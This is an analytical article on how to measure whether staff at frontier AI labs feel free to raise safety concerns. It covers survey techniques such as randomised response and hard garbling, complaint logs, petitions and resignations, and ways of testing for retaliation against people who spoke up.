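The added randomness makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the 36.7% is √(0.367 × 0.633 ÷ 300), or 2.8 percentage points. Dividing by 4/6 raises it to 4.2 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would have a margin of about 5 points. Randomised response would need around 750 people to match that.

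The method works only if people give the answer the die requires, and someone with nothing to hide may dislike saying "yes". If half of those who roll a 1 answer "no" instead, the estimate falls from 30% to 17.5%. If all of them do, it falls to 5%. Tests by Chuang and colleagues (2020), cited by Boudreau and colleagues, found that respondents often disobey and give the least sensitive answer. The assessor can't correct for this, because nobody knows how many people disobeyed.

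Disobeying the die also removes the protection. Once people who roll a 1 stop saying "yes", every remaining "yes" is probably true, so people who did withhold a concern have reason to say "no" as well. In theory, this leaves randomised response no better than a direct question. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) tested this prediction in laboratory experiments and found that randomised response worked better than predicted. But when participants could learn from others' experience, their behaviour moved closer to the theory. The 2019 version of the paper concluded that organisations can't rely on randomised response for systematic use.

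Boudreau and colleagues also cite a validation study by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016) as evidence that randomised response works better than direct questions in large one-off surveys. But if a lab repeats its survey every year, staff have more time to learn that they can ignore the die.

### Hard garbling

Hard garbling takes the die away from the respondent. Everyone answers truthfully, and the software changes a fixed share of "no" answers to "yes". It never changes a "yes". With a switch rate of 20%:

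share recorded as "yes" = *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

*p* = (share recorded as "yes" − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

If 90 of 300 people withheld a concern and say so, the software should switch about 42 of the other 210 answers to yes, for a total of 132 yes answers, or 44%. The estimated share who withheld a concern is then (44 − 20) ÷ 0.8, or 30%. The standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 300) ÷ 0.8, or 3.6 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points.

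The assessor can reduce the margin by fixing the number of switches instead of leaving it to chance, which Boudreau and colleagues call blocking. If the software preselects exactly 60 of the 300 respondents and records "yes" for each, the margin falls from 7.0 to about 5.8 points. However, blocked answers protect people less if the data leaks.

| 300 people, true share 30% | Expected "yes" answers | Margin of error | Chance that a "yes" is true | Chance that a "no" is false |
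|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, all honest | 90 | ±5 points | 100% | 0% |
| Randomised response | 110 | ±8 points | 68% | 8% |
| Hard garbling at 20% | 132 | ±7 points | 68% | 0% |

With these settings, a recorded "yes" is equally incriminating under randomised response and hard garbling, whatever the true share, but hard garbling gives a more precise estimate. The direct question looks best only because the table is based on honest answers. If half of the 90 people lied, a direct question would give the assessor a precise but wrong estimate of 15%, plus or minus 4 points.

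A vindictive manager may act on a 68% chance of being right. The protection is also weaker where many people have withheld concerns. In a safety team where 16 of 30 people had done so, a recorded "yes" would be true about 85% of the time. Raising the switch rate to 43% would lower the chance from 68% to 50% when the true share is 30%, but the margin of error would grow to almost 10 points.

Garbling suits one or two yes-or-no questions but not the rest of the questionnaire, because follow-up questions about a concern would reveal which "yes" answers were real. An assessor who finds that 30% of staff withheld a concern still has to ask how many had one. If 50% did, the silence rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 12 points for 300 respondents. Garbling is also too imprecise for small groups, because the margin on a 30% result is about 22 points with 30 respondents.

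### List experiments

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a count. The assessor randomly splits the staff into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycled to work this week", and reports how many are true without saying which. The other does the same with those four plus "I withheld a safety concern this year". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of staff withheld a concern.

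With 150 people per group and a standard deviation of about 1 in each, the margin of error is roughly 23 percentage points, so the method needs a very large lab. Someone for whom all five statements are true also reveals the sensitive one by answering "five". Like randomised response, the method relies on respondents to follow instructions, and Boudreau and colleagues point out that managers could tell employees to always report the smallest plausible number.

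### Why noise can make people more willing to speak

The theory behind hard garbling covers how a company acts on complaints as well as how it stores them. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a game between a principal, such as a board, an agent who may misbehave, such as an executive, and a monitor who sees what the agent does. The executive threatens to punish the monitor if the board intervenes. If the board intervenes only after a complaint, any intervention tells the executive that someone complained. This makes the threat effective, so a board that responds too directly to complaints stops receiving them.

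The board can protect complainants by sometimes reviewing teams that haven't complained. Suppose that 5 of 100 teams complain about a launch decision. If the board reviews only those 5, every review identifies a team that complained. If it also reviews a random fifth of the other 95 teams, it carries out 24 reviews, and only about one in five follows a complaint.

Boudreau and colleagues apply the same logic to surveys. In their model, a person who has something to report does so if:

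personal benefit + (1 − switch rate) × (benefit to others − chance of a leak × cost of a leak) ≥ 0

The switch rate makes answering "no" less protective, because the software might record "yes" anyway. A leaked "yes" also does less harm, because the harm depends on how sure the manager is that the person meant "yes".

For example, suppose the personal benefit is 1, the benefit to others is 2, the chance of a leak is 10%, and the harm from a leak is 40 if the manager is certain. With a direct question, the total is 1 + (2 − 4), or −1, and the person keeps quiet. With 20% garbling, the manager is only 68% sure. If the harm falls in proportion, to about 27, the total is 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 2.7), or about 0.4, and the person reports.

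This requires the manager to understand garbling. A manager who doesn't might punish everyone recorded as "yes", including people with nothing to report. The 2024 slides add that managers may threaten harsher retaliation over time, and that some staff may start to accuse managers who have done nothing wrong. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's theory suggests starting with mild consequences and adding noise until people are willing to complain. The organisation can then respond more strongly while keeping the noise constant.

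### The garment-factory experiment

Boudreau and colleagues ran the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory. They worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. An outside research institute telephoned 2,245 workers from two factories outside working hours, at times when they could talk privately. The researchers randomly varied whether the survey used 20% hard garbling, whether the interviewer chatted to build trust, and whether the survey asked for the worker's team and supervisor.

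| Worker reports that a supervisor... | Basic direct survey | Increase from garbling |
|---|---|---|
| threatened them | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) |
| physically harassed them | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) |
| sexually harassed them | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) |

Neither chatting nor leaving out the team questions had a clear effect. This casts doubt on the assumption that removing names from a form is enough to make people answer honestly.

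The percentage increases look dramatic partly because the starting rates were low. About six of roughly 400 workers reported physical harassment in the basic survey. The size of the effect is also less certain than the paper's standard errors suggest. Those errors account for blocking, which the researchers had not originally planned to do. The slides use the planned method, which gives an increase in reports of physical harassment of about 1 to 8 percentage points. All three increases remain statistically significant with that method.

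The researchers checked whether garbling had simply confused people. About 9% of workers in the garbled survey got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. Counting all of those workers as "no" still left increases of 3.6 to 3.8 points. The researchers also asked everyone directly about another sensitive matter, whether supervisors obstructed requests for leave. Workers who had just answered garbled questions were no more likely than the others to say "yes", which suggests that the script hadn't made them more trusting in general.

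It is still unclear why garbling worked. Unlike the direct script, the garbling script told workers that the system was "set up so that it's safe to report an issue", and some may have responded to this reassurance rather than to the arithmetic. Workers also had to trust the interviewer, who heard their real answer before entering it as a code. The researchers discarded all 101 interviews by one interviewer who failed to follow the data-entry procedure.

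More fundamentally, nobody knew the true rate of harassment. The researchers assumed that workers made no false accusations, which is plausible where reporting carries a heavy stigma. At an AI lab, someone who opposes a launch might be more willing to exaggerate. In Chassang and Zehnder's laboratory experiments, false accusations caused a small but persistent bias.

The researchers also estimated that in teams where at least one interviewed worker reported physical harassment under garbling, the chance that another did was only 14%. They concluded that a company that waits for a second complaint before it investigates will miss most cases. But they interviewed a median of seven workers per team, and teams averaged 53 workers. At the estimated rate of 5.7%, a team of 53 would have about three victims. The advice not to wait is still sensible, because the other two might never complain.

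A follow-up may answer some of these questions. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main result was replicated in a community survey and a pilot. The researchers planned a new trial with 5,377 workers to compare direct questions with garbling at 1% and at 20%, using scripts with similar reassurances. To test for false reports, they also planned to ask about fatal accidents, which they can check against newspaper articles. The trial's registry entry (Boudreau, 2026), last updated in January 2026, lists no results.

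If 1% garbling works as well as 20%, a lab could collect much more precise data. Such a result could mean that people value even a little deniability, or that they don't follow the probabilities. Lab employees probably understand probability better than most respondents, so they may notice how little protection 1% gives.

Lab employees may also be harder to reassure. Boudreau and colleagues concede that randomised response can be better when people don't trust the survey operator, because the respondent controls the die. A lab could partly solve this by having each person's own device switch answers before sending them, and by letting staff inspect the code. No one has published a test of hard garbling at an AI lab.

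### What non-response can hide

No method of asking can show whether people who don't reply have withheld concerns. Suppose a survey goes to all 500 staff at a lab, 300 reply, and 90 of those (30%) say they withheld a concern. If none of the 200 non-respondents withheld one, the true share is 90 out of 500, or 18%. If all of them did, it is 290 out of 500, or 58%. The replies alone can't narrow this range, even if every answer is honest.

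The width of the range always equals the share of people who didn't reply, here 40 points, so a larger lab with the same response rate would have a range just as wide. If 450 people had replied and the result were still 30%, the range would be 27% to 37%. Garbling adds a margin of error. If that margin is 7 points either side of the 30%, the range for 300 replies becomes roughly 14% to 62%.

The extremes are unlikely, and an assessor may reasonably assume something milder, for example that non-respondents are at least as likely as respondents to have withheld a concern, but no more than twice as likely. The range is then 30% to 42%. The assessor should state that assumption openly, because the range depends heavily on it.

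Following up with a sample of non-respondents is better than assuming how they would have answered. The operator could pick 50 of the 200 at random and have an outside interviewer contact them. Suppose that 40 agree to talk and 20 of those withheld a concern. The estimate for the whole lab is then 34% if none of the other 10 withheld a concern and 42% if all of them did. Allowing for the small sample widens the range to about 29% to 47%. The operator has to know who hasn't replied, which is difficult in an anonymous survey, but staff could send a separate "I have replied" message that carries no answers.

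The reasons for non-response also matter. In the factory experiment, 37% of the workers the researchers tried to recruit didn't take part, so the rate of physical harassment could have been anywhere from about 4% to 41%, depending on how many of them had been harassed. But the main reason they didn't take part was that the researchers couldn't reach them by phone, and 96% of the workers who were reached agreed to participate. A team's estimated harassment rate also didn't predict whether its members responded. At a lab where everyone received the survey and 40% ignored it, fear would be a much more plausible explanation.

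### The AIWI and Coventry University survey

AIWI and Coventry University are running a survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how people evaluate concerns, and where they take them. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. Coventry's ethics board approved the structure and questions.

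Because AIWI works without the labs' help, it can't use a staff list to check who is replying. It also promises anonymity and lets people skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI describes four ways to detect impostors, but each either weakens anonymity or lets some impostors through.

| Check | What it can catch | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting through known routes | Strangers who find the survey online | A link that only a few people received identifies them more closely |
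| Monitoring how people complete the survey | Bots and careless answers | It requires data on respondents' behaviour |
| Trivial questions that only insiders could answer | Most outsiders | The answers may reveal an employer that the person chose not to name |
| Removing contradictory answers | Some invented replies | Frightened people may also be vague or inconsistent |

The survey page contradicts itself on the second check. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says "We monitor metadata on survey completion and inconsistent navigation patterns". It may mean that it collects no IP addresses or device details but does record how people move through the pages. Employees can't be sure of that from the page, and those most worried about exposure are the most likely to notice the contradiction.

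None of the checks would stop a lab's own managers from taking part. They know the insider details and could submit flattering answers. AIWI tells respondents that it won't compare or rank companies, which reduces the incentive to do this but also means the survey won't show whether speaking up is safer at one lab than at another.

A cooperating lab could verify employment without learning who said what. For example, an outside operator could put single-use codes in identical envelopes and let each employee draw one. The code would prove that the respondent works at the lab, but nobody else would know who held it.

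AIWI's public role may also affect who replies. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wrote an opinion piece with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's actions keep contradicting its words. Employees who agree may be keener to take part than those who think their lab treats critics fairly. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he was told the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Since AIWI is an outside group that works on AI safety, some worried employees may now think it too risky to answer its questions.

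These pressures bias the answers in opposite directions, so nobody can tell whether the survey will overstate or understate fear. Calculating bounds to account for non-response won't help much. If 100 people replied from a workforce of 10,000 and 90 of them reported fear, the true share of the workforce could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%. The survey can still show what kinds of barriers exist and how insiders describe them.

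AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of December 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* reports that in AIWI's earlier survey of frontier lab employees, about half of respondents weren't confident they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. According to AIWI, none of the respondents were confident that others would understand their concerns or act on them.

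The reliability of that 100% depends on how many people answered and how AIWI found them. By the same arithmetic as for test reports to a hotline, the true share could be as low as 74% with ten randomly chosen respondents, or 97% with a hundred. If the respondents volunteered because they were already worried, neither limit would apply.

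## Reading complaint records, departures and public dissent

Complaint logs, resignations and public statements do not depend on staff answering a survey, so an assessor can use them to check a survey's results. But a rise in almost any of these figures is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the lab has more problems or that its staff have become more willing to talk about them.

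### More recorded errors in better-led hospital units

Edmondson encountered this ambiguity when she studied medication errors in eight units chosen at random from two teaching hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and relationships to have fewer errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, reports that she found the opposite.

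Trained investigators looked for errors over six months by reviewing patients' charts, visiting each unit daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. Units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Ratings of the unit's relationships and performance had almost the same correlation with error rates.

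Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly they discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error showed no relationship with leadership, which counts against the idea that well-led units had patients more prone to drug problems. The most direct evidence is that the correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart review also found.

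The units had visibly different atmospheres. In one of the punitive units, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse who had made a mistake was "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

With only eight units, however, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.05 to 0.95, and chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 0.79 and 0.31. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate actual errors from detected ones, so nobody knows whether the open units made fewer mistakes. But ranking these units by recorded errors would still have put some of the best-led ones at the bottom.

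Later research on nursing units shows that the count can also fall as a unit improves. Units that systematically collected and shared safety information reported fewer medication errors, and the difference was larger where nurses trusted their manager. Both results can be right, because trust leads people to report a larger share of errors and good practice leaves fewer errors to report.

Voluntary reports can also miss nearly all errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a comparison at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for each one that staff reported. An AI lab's closest equivalents to patient charts are its test results, monitoring logs and records of failed safeguards. An assessor could pick 40 serious faults from those files and check how many staff raised. If they raised 10, the assessor should ask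 about the other 30, some of which staff may never have noticed.

### Hotline reports and later lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal hotline reports from more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them. This is evidence against treating the number of reports as mainly a measure of how many problems a company has.

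*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by the two researchers, gives effect sizes and describes an earlier version of their study, which covered just over 900 companies.

| Difference for one standard deviation more hotline use | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
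| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

If hotline use follows a bell-shaped distribution, a company one standard deviation above average uses its hotline more than 84% of companies do. For a company facing 25 lawsuits, that large a difference in use corresponds to about one fewer lawsuit the next year.

Good management could explain both the higher number of reports and the lower number of lawsuits. Companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less, and a well-run company may promote its hotline and avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons. The study therefore doesn't show that a lab could prevent lawsuits by pushing staff to file more reports. It is better evidence against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign, although an average across companies can't show whether a sudden increase at one lab reflects more trust in the hotline or more problems. The data came from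 NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems and benefits if people think they work.

Most hotline reports have nothing to do with the safety of a product. In Stubben and Welch's data, 54.9% concerned HR issues such as harassment and discrimination, and 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Workplace safety usually means injuries, not dangerous models, so an assessor of an AI lab has to count AI safety concerns separately.

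### Nine indicators and their rival readings

The table gives a calculation for each indicator and two ways to explain a high figure.

| Indicator | Calculation | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | Safety concerns logged in a year ÷ average headcount × 100 | Staff trust the channels | The lab has more problems |
| Share made anonymously | Anonymous reports ÷ all reports | Staff trust the anonymous channel | Staff are afraid to give their names |
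| Share going outside first | Cases that began with a regulator, journalist or other outsider ÷ all known cases | Staff know their rights and feel free to use them | Staff have given up on internal channels |
| Share upheld | Concerns that investigators found justified ÷ concerns closed | Investigators are fair | Staff raise only what they can prove |
| Time to close | Median days from a report to a reasoned answer | Investigators are thorough | Nobody is working on the case |
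| Recorded dissent | Release decisions with a written objection ÷ all release decisions | People can object on the record | Leaders keep overriding objections |
| Repeat use | People who reported again ÷ past reporters who had another concern | Their first experience was good | Nobody fixed the first problem |
| Safety team departures | Leavers in a year ÷ average team size | Rival employers want them | They have lost hope of changing anything |
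| Safety concerns in exit interviews | Leavers who mention one ÷ leavers interviewed | Leavers feel free to be frank | They kept quiet until they had nothing to lose |

A low figure is just as ambiguous. Few anonymous reports might mean that people are happy to give their names, or that they avoid the channel because they don't believe it's anonymous. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes press reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails and Slack messages to work out who had seen leaked information. Employees who read that might doubt any promise of anonymity, even for a channel that an outside firm runs.

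A high share of upheld complaints may mean that a lab has made staff afraid to raise concerns without proof. Suppose 100 people have a concern and 30 of them are right. If everyone speaks up, investigators uphold 30% of the complaints. If only the 20 people with the strongest evidence do, and 16 of them are right, investigators uphold 80%, but nobody hears about the other 14 real problems.

Time to close is misleading when a company leaves out open cases. If a lab has closed 20 of 30 reports in a median of 15 days and the other 10 have been open for six months, the 15-day figure is accurate for the closed cases but doesn't reflect the delays in the rest. The share of cases still open after 90 days, here a third, is harder to misread.

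To examine recorded dissent, the assessor needs the papers from each release decision and staff survey answers about launches. If 15 people report having had a concern about a launch, but the records of all 12 launches that year contain no objection, concerns are going unraised or unrecorded. The assessor should also read how the decision-maker answered each recorded objection. If every launch record contains one objection and the word "noted", the lab is treating dissent as a formality.

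Repeat use may be the most informative indicator in the table, because past reporters know from experience how the company responds. Suppose 20 people reported a concern last year, 10 of them had another this year, and 4 of those 10 raised it. Their silence rate is 60%. If the rate among everyone else is 40%, the experience of reporting may have discouraged them, although ten people are too few to be sure. The company's log can't show how many past reporters had a new concern, so measuring repeat use also requires a survey question.

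### Comparing the log with a survey

Suppose a survey implies that 120 of a lab's 1,000 staff had a serious safety concern in the past year, and the logs contain reports from 30 people. If all 30 are among the 120, the other 90, or 75%, didn't use a logged channel.

Some of the 90 may have told a manager informally, so the 75% can't be treated as the share who stayed silent. The survey can separate them from those who told nobody.

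| What the 120 people did | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used a logged channel | 30 | 25% |
| Told a manager or another leader, with no record | 36 | 30% |
| Told nobody who could act | 54 | 45% |

The silence rate here is 45%, so treating everyone missing from the log as silent would overstate it by 30 percentage points. The overstatement is probably largest in teams with approachable managers, where people least need a formal channel. An assessor who compared teams by the share missing from the log could therefore score the healthiest teams too low.

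The 75% is also uncertain. If the 120 comes from 36 of 300 randomly chosen respondents, the true number is probably between 83 and 157, and the share who didn't use a logged channel is probably between 64% and 81%. These ranges don't account for non-response. The 30 is uncertain too. If 10 of the reports are anonymous, they could all come from one person, or from people who also reported by name, so there may be as few as 20 separate reporters. Some reporters may have left before the survey, and others may have filed concerns they wouldn't call serious. The survey and the log should cover the same 12 months and the same groups of workers.

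A mismatch in the other direction is even more useful. If survey answers imply that 45 people used the hotline or went to the safety team, but the logs contain only 30, either some people misremember or the company is losing reports. The assessor can look for any missing reports in the inboxes of the teams that receive them.

### Who goes outside first

A company can't use its own records to calculate the share of concerns that staff report outside first, because it learns of an outside report only if a regulator calls or a news story appears. Researchers who start from public cases can't calculate it either, because they don't see the concerns that stayed inside the company.

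*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation and half to an outsider. By the time they made their final report, at least 83% had gone to an outsider.

AIWI chose its 22 published cases from more than 70 that it found at AI and technology companies. Its finding that most people first raised concerns internally covers only the six cases with named whistleblowers. In its announcement, AIWI describes internal channels as coming first in all six, but it labels only four as starting internally. The other two are the cases of Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal documents, and the Right to Warn signatories. AIWI labels all 16 anonymous cases as external, so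 only 4 of the 22 published cases (18%) are labeled as starting internally.

The true share is higher than 18%, because the labels for anonymous cases describe how a story became public and can leave out earlier events. In one anonymous case, safety staff at X and xAI had repeatedly warned management. The six named cases are also a poor guide to frontier labs today. They include a Tesla employee worried about driver-assistance software and a Google employee who objected in 2018 to a censored search engine.

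Selection bias would remain even if the labels were perfect. Suppose 100 people at a lab raise a concern, 90 to a manager first and 10 straight to an outsider. If managers resolve 80 of the 90 concerns and the other 10 people then go to an outsider, the public sees 20 cases. Half of those began internally, compared with 90% of all the concerns raised. Beri and Baker's 50% fits both this scenario and one in which half of all whistleblowers start outside. They acknowledge that their sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower managed to make a report. People who complained internally, got nowhere and gave up appear in neither collection.

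In the 2018 version of their hotline study, Stubben and Welch found no evidence that staff with a busier internal hotline were more or less likely to go to regulators.

### The 2026 petition and open statements by serving staff

In July 2026, staff at several labs published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company dismissed all three. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, lists the number of OpenAI signatories as 394. That is about 3.8% of the company, based on the LinkedIn headcount of 10,473 that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

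These signatures are weak evidence that OpenAI's staff can disagree with their employer, because they could sign without disagreeing with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Axios (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. The petition also called for government action and didn't criticise any company's decisions.

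*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories as it stood on the day the petition appeared, when 267 of the 1,134 (24%) were anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid online abuse or questions from a future employer, and others may not have trusted their own company's endorsement. Four of the five current employees who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter, which criticised the labs, were anonymous. Five people are far too few for a firm comparison, but we would expect this difference if people hide their names more often when their message is unwelcome. The 2026 list gives an employer for each anonymous signatory, so an assessor could compare the share of anonymous signatories at each lab.

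Participation rates are less useful for ranking labs. thezvi quotes a count from the day of publication in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The Google figure appears to divide signatories from all of Google, including its cloud business, by a much smaller headcount. The organisers may also have had more contacts at some labs than at others. thezvi notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. Its staff may have disagreed with the petition, never received it or been afraid to sign.

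Individual statements carry more risk for the speaker. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. At OpenAI, Mikita Balesni gave a similar estimate, and Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

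Such posts can be read as a sign of freedom, because people with valuable jobs criticised their employer under their own names, and Korbak even said that being allowed to do so was a reason for being happy. They can also be read as a sign that staff appeal to the public because they can't change anything inside the company. An employee who can get a launch delayed by talking to an executive has little reason to post about it.

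What someone says helps to separate these readings. Warning that AI is dangerous carries little risk at a lab whose leaders agree, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Opposing a particular decision by one's own employer is a harder test. Joshua Achiam publicly criticised OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit groups in autumn 2025, and he was still at the company when he signed the petition the following July. In between, OpenAI dissolved the Mission Alignment team that he led. His criticism and the team's dissolution may be unrelated, but someone who checked only whether he still had a job would have missed the dissolution.

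A public statement is good evidence that internal routes failed if dated messages show that the person raised the same concern internally and received no reasoned answer. It is much weaker evidence if the person never raised it internally, or if leaders investigated and explained why they disagreed. Few public posts include this history, so the assessor has to ask for it.

The evidence from OpenAI changed within three weeks of Korbak's post on 11 September. On 1 October, the company confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, whom press reports named as Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). In their letter, Korbak and colleagues describe an earlier culture in which staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. That praise is credible because it comes from people in a dispute with the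 company. Their fear that former colleagues are now afraid to speak is a weaker claim, because they no longer work there and have a stake in how people see the dismissals.

An assessor could test that claim by counting critical posts by serving staff before and after 1 October, at OpenAI and at another lab. Suppose such posts fell from 40 a month to 15 at OpenAI and from 50 to 45 at Anthropic. Fading public interest in Coxon's resignation would affect both labs, so it would explain only a small part of the drop at OpenAI. A new social media rule at OpenAI could still explain the rest, and the assessor would need to ask staff whether they saw that rule as a response to the firings.

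### What resignations can show

Coxon gave up unvested equity when he left Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months and that his equity would not start to vest for another two months, although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Giving up the equity makes it more likely that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that Anthropic ignored or punished him. He said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He objected that pressure to race would force labs to cut corners, and no internal channel could have resolved that.

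David Robinson's departure from OpenAI comes closer to a complaint about the company's own practices. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he had led transparency work on its safety team. Over three and a half years, he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies weren't careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and that OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

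Robinson was in a good position to see how OpenAI handled warnings before a launch. He may have left because speaking up seemed futile, or because he disagreed with OpenAI about how much caution is enough. To tell which, an assessor would need to know what objections he raised before those 12 launches, who he raised them with, and what happened next.

A count of departures from safety teams would include Robinson but not Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Safety teams are also small, so their counts vary a lot by chance. If 12% of a lab's staff leave each year, a safety team of 30 would lose three or four people on average, but it would lose six or more in about one year in seven by chance alone. It helps to use several years of data and to compare safety teams with research teams whose members have similar job offers.

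Departures also change the results of later surveys. Suppose 12 of the 30 people in a safety team feel unable to raise concerns, and 6 of those 12 resign. Before the team hires anyone, the share who feel unable to speak has fallen from 40% to 25%, although nothing has improved for those who stayed. After a wave of resignations at OpenAI in 2024, Fortune (2024) asked whether the remaining safety staff shared their former colleagues' concerns and felt empowered to act. To find out, an assessor can compare the earlier and later answers of the people who stayed, if the survey operator can link them without revealing names to the company.

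Many leavers will give HR a polite reason in an exit interview, because they may still need a reference or the company's permission to sell shares. An outside interviewer who calls six months later may hear a different reason. That interviewer should use the same questions as the staff survey. If 10 of 20 leavers describe a concern they never raised, the share among remaining staff may be lower, because people with concerns may be more likely to leave. The assessor can take those ten concerns to the lab, without the leavers' names, and check whether anyone still working there has raised them.

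## Testing whether people who spoke up were punished

Whether a lab punished someone for raising a concern depends on what would have happened to that person without the report, which nobody can observe. An engineer who loses a project a month after objecting to a launch might have lost it anyway in a reorganisation. An assessor can estimate the effect of reporting across a group by comparing people who reported with similar colleagues who didn't. For a single person, the assessor has to examine how managers reached their decision.

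### Comparing reporters with similar colleagues

The assessor starts with everyone who put their name to a safety concern in a given period. For each of them, the assessor finds several colleagues who had the same kind of job, level, length of service and recent ratings on the day of the report. An outside analyst should do the matching, because a list of reporters is exactly what a vindictive manager would want. The analyst then compares the two groups over the year before and the year after. With 40 reporters and five matched colleagues for each, the results might look like this:

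| | Reporters, before → after | Colleagues, before → after | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 5) | 3.8 → 3.4 | 3.8 → 3.7 | −0.3 |
| Share leading a project | 50% → 35% | 50% → 48% | −13 points |
| Promoted within a year | 5% | 10% | −5 points |
| Left within a year | 10% | 5% | +5 points |

Subtracting the colleagues' change removes the effect of anything that applied to everyone, such as a harsher rating system. The same table can include pay, equity grants and computing allocations if the lab keeps records of them.

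The rating gap is only a rough estimate. If individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error is nearly 0.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. The average of 3.4 also covers only the 36 reporters who stayed. If the four who left had each received a 2, the average would have been about 3.3.

A difference between the groups doesn't prove punishment, because people who raise concerns may be unlike their colleagues in ways that matching misses. For example, they may be confident researchers with offers from other labs, who would leave more often however their employer treated them. They may also resign because the company rejected their concern, which suggests that speaking up was futile but isn't a penalty. Counting dismissals separately from resignations helps, although someone who resigns after losing every project has arguably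 been pushed out.

Some employees are already in a dispute when they report a concern. An employee who expects to be dismissed has a reason to file a report, since the law may then offer some protection. Their ratings would be falling before the report and would probably have kept falling without it, so the analyst should look at several earlier review periods, not just the last one. But an early decline can also be the start of the punishment if the person had been raising the problem in meetings for months before filing. The analyst should therefore measure from the date a manager first heard the concern, not the date of the report.

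A useful check is to compare staff whose managers knew they had reported a concern with staff whose managers didn't. Since both groups are made up of people willing to report, punishment is a much better explanation than personality if only those whose managers knew lost projects.

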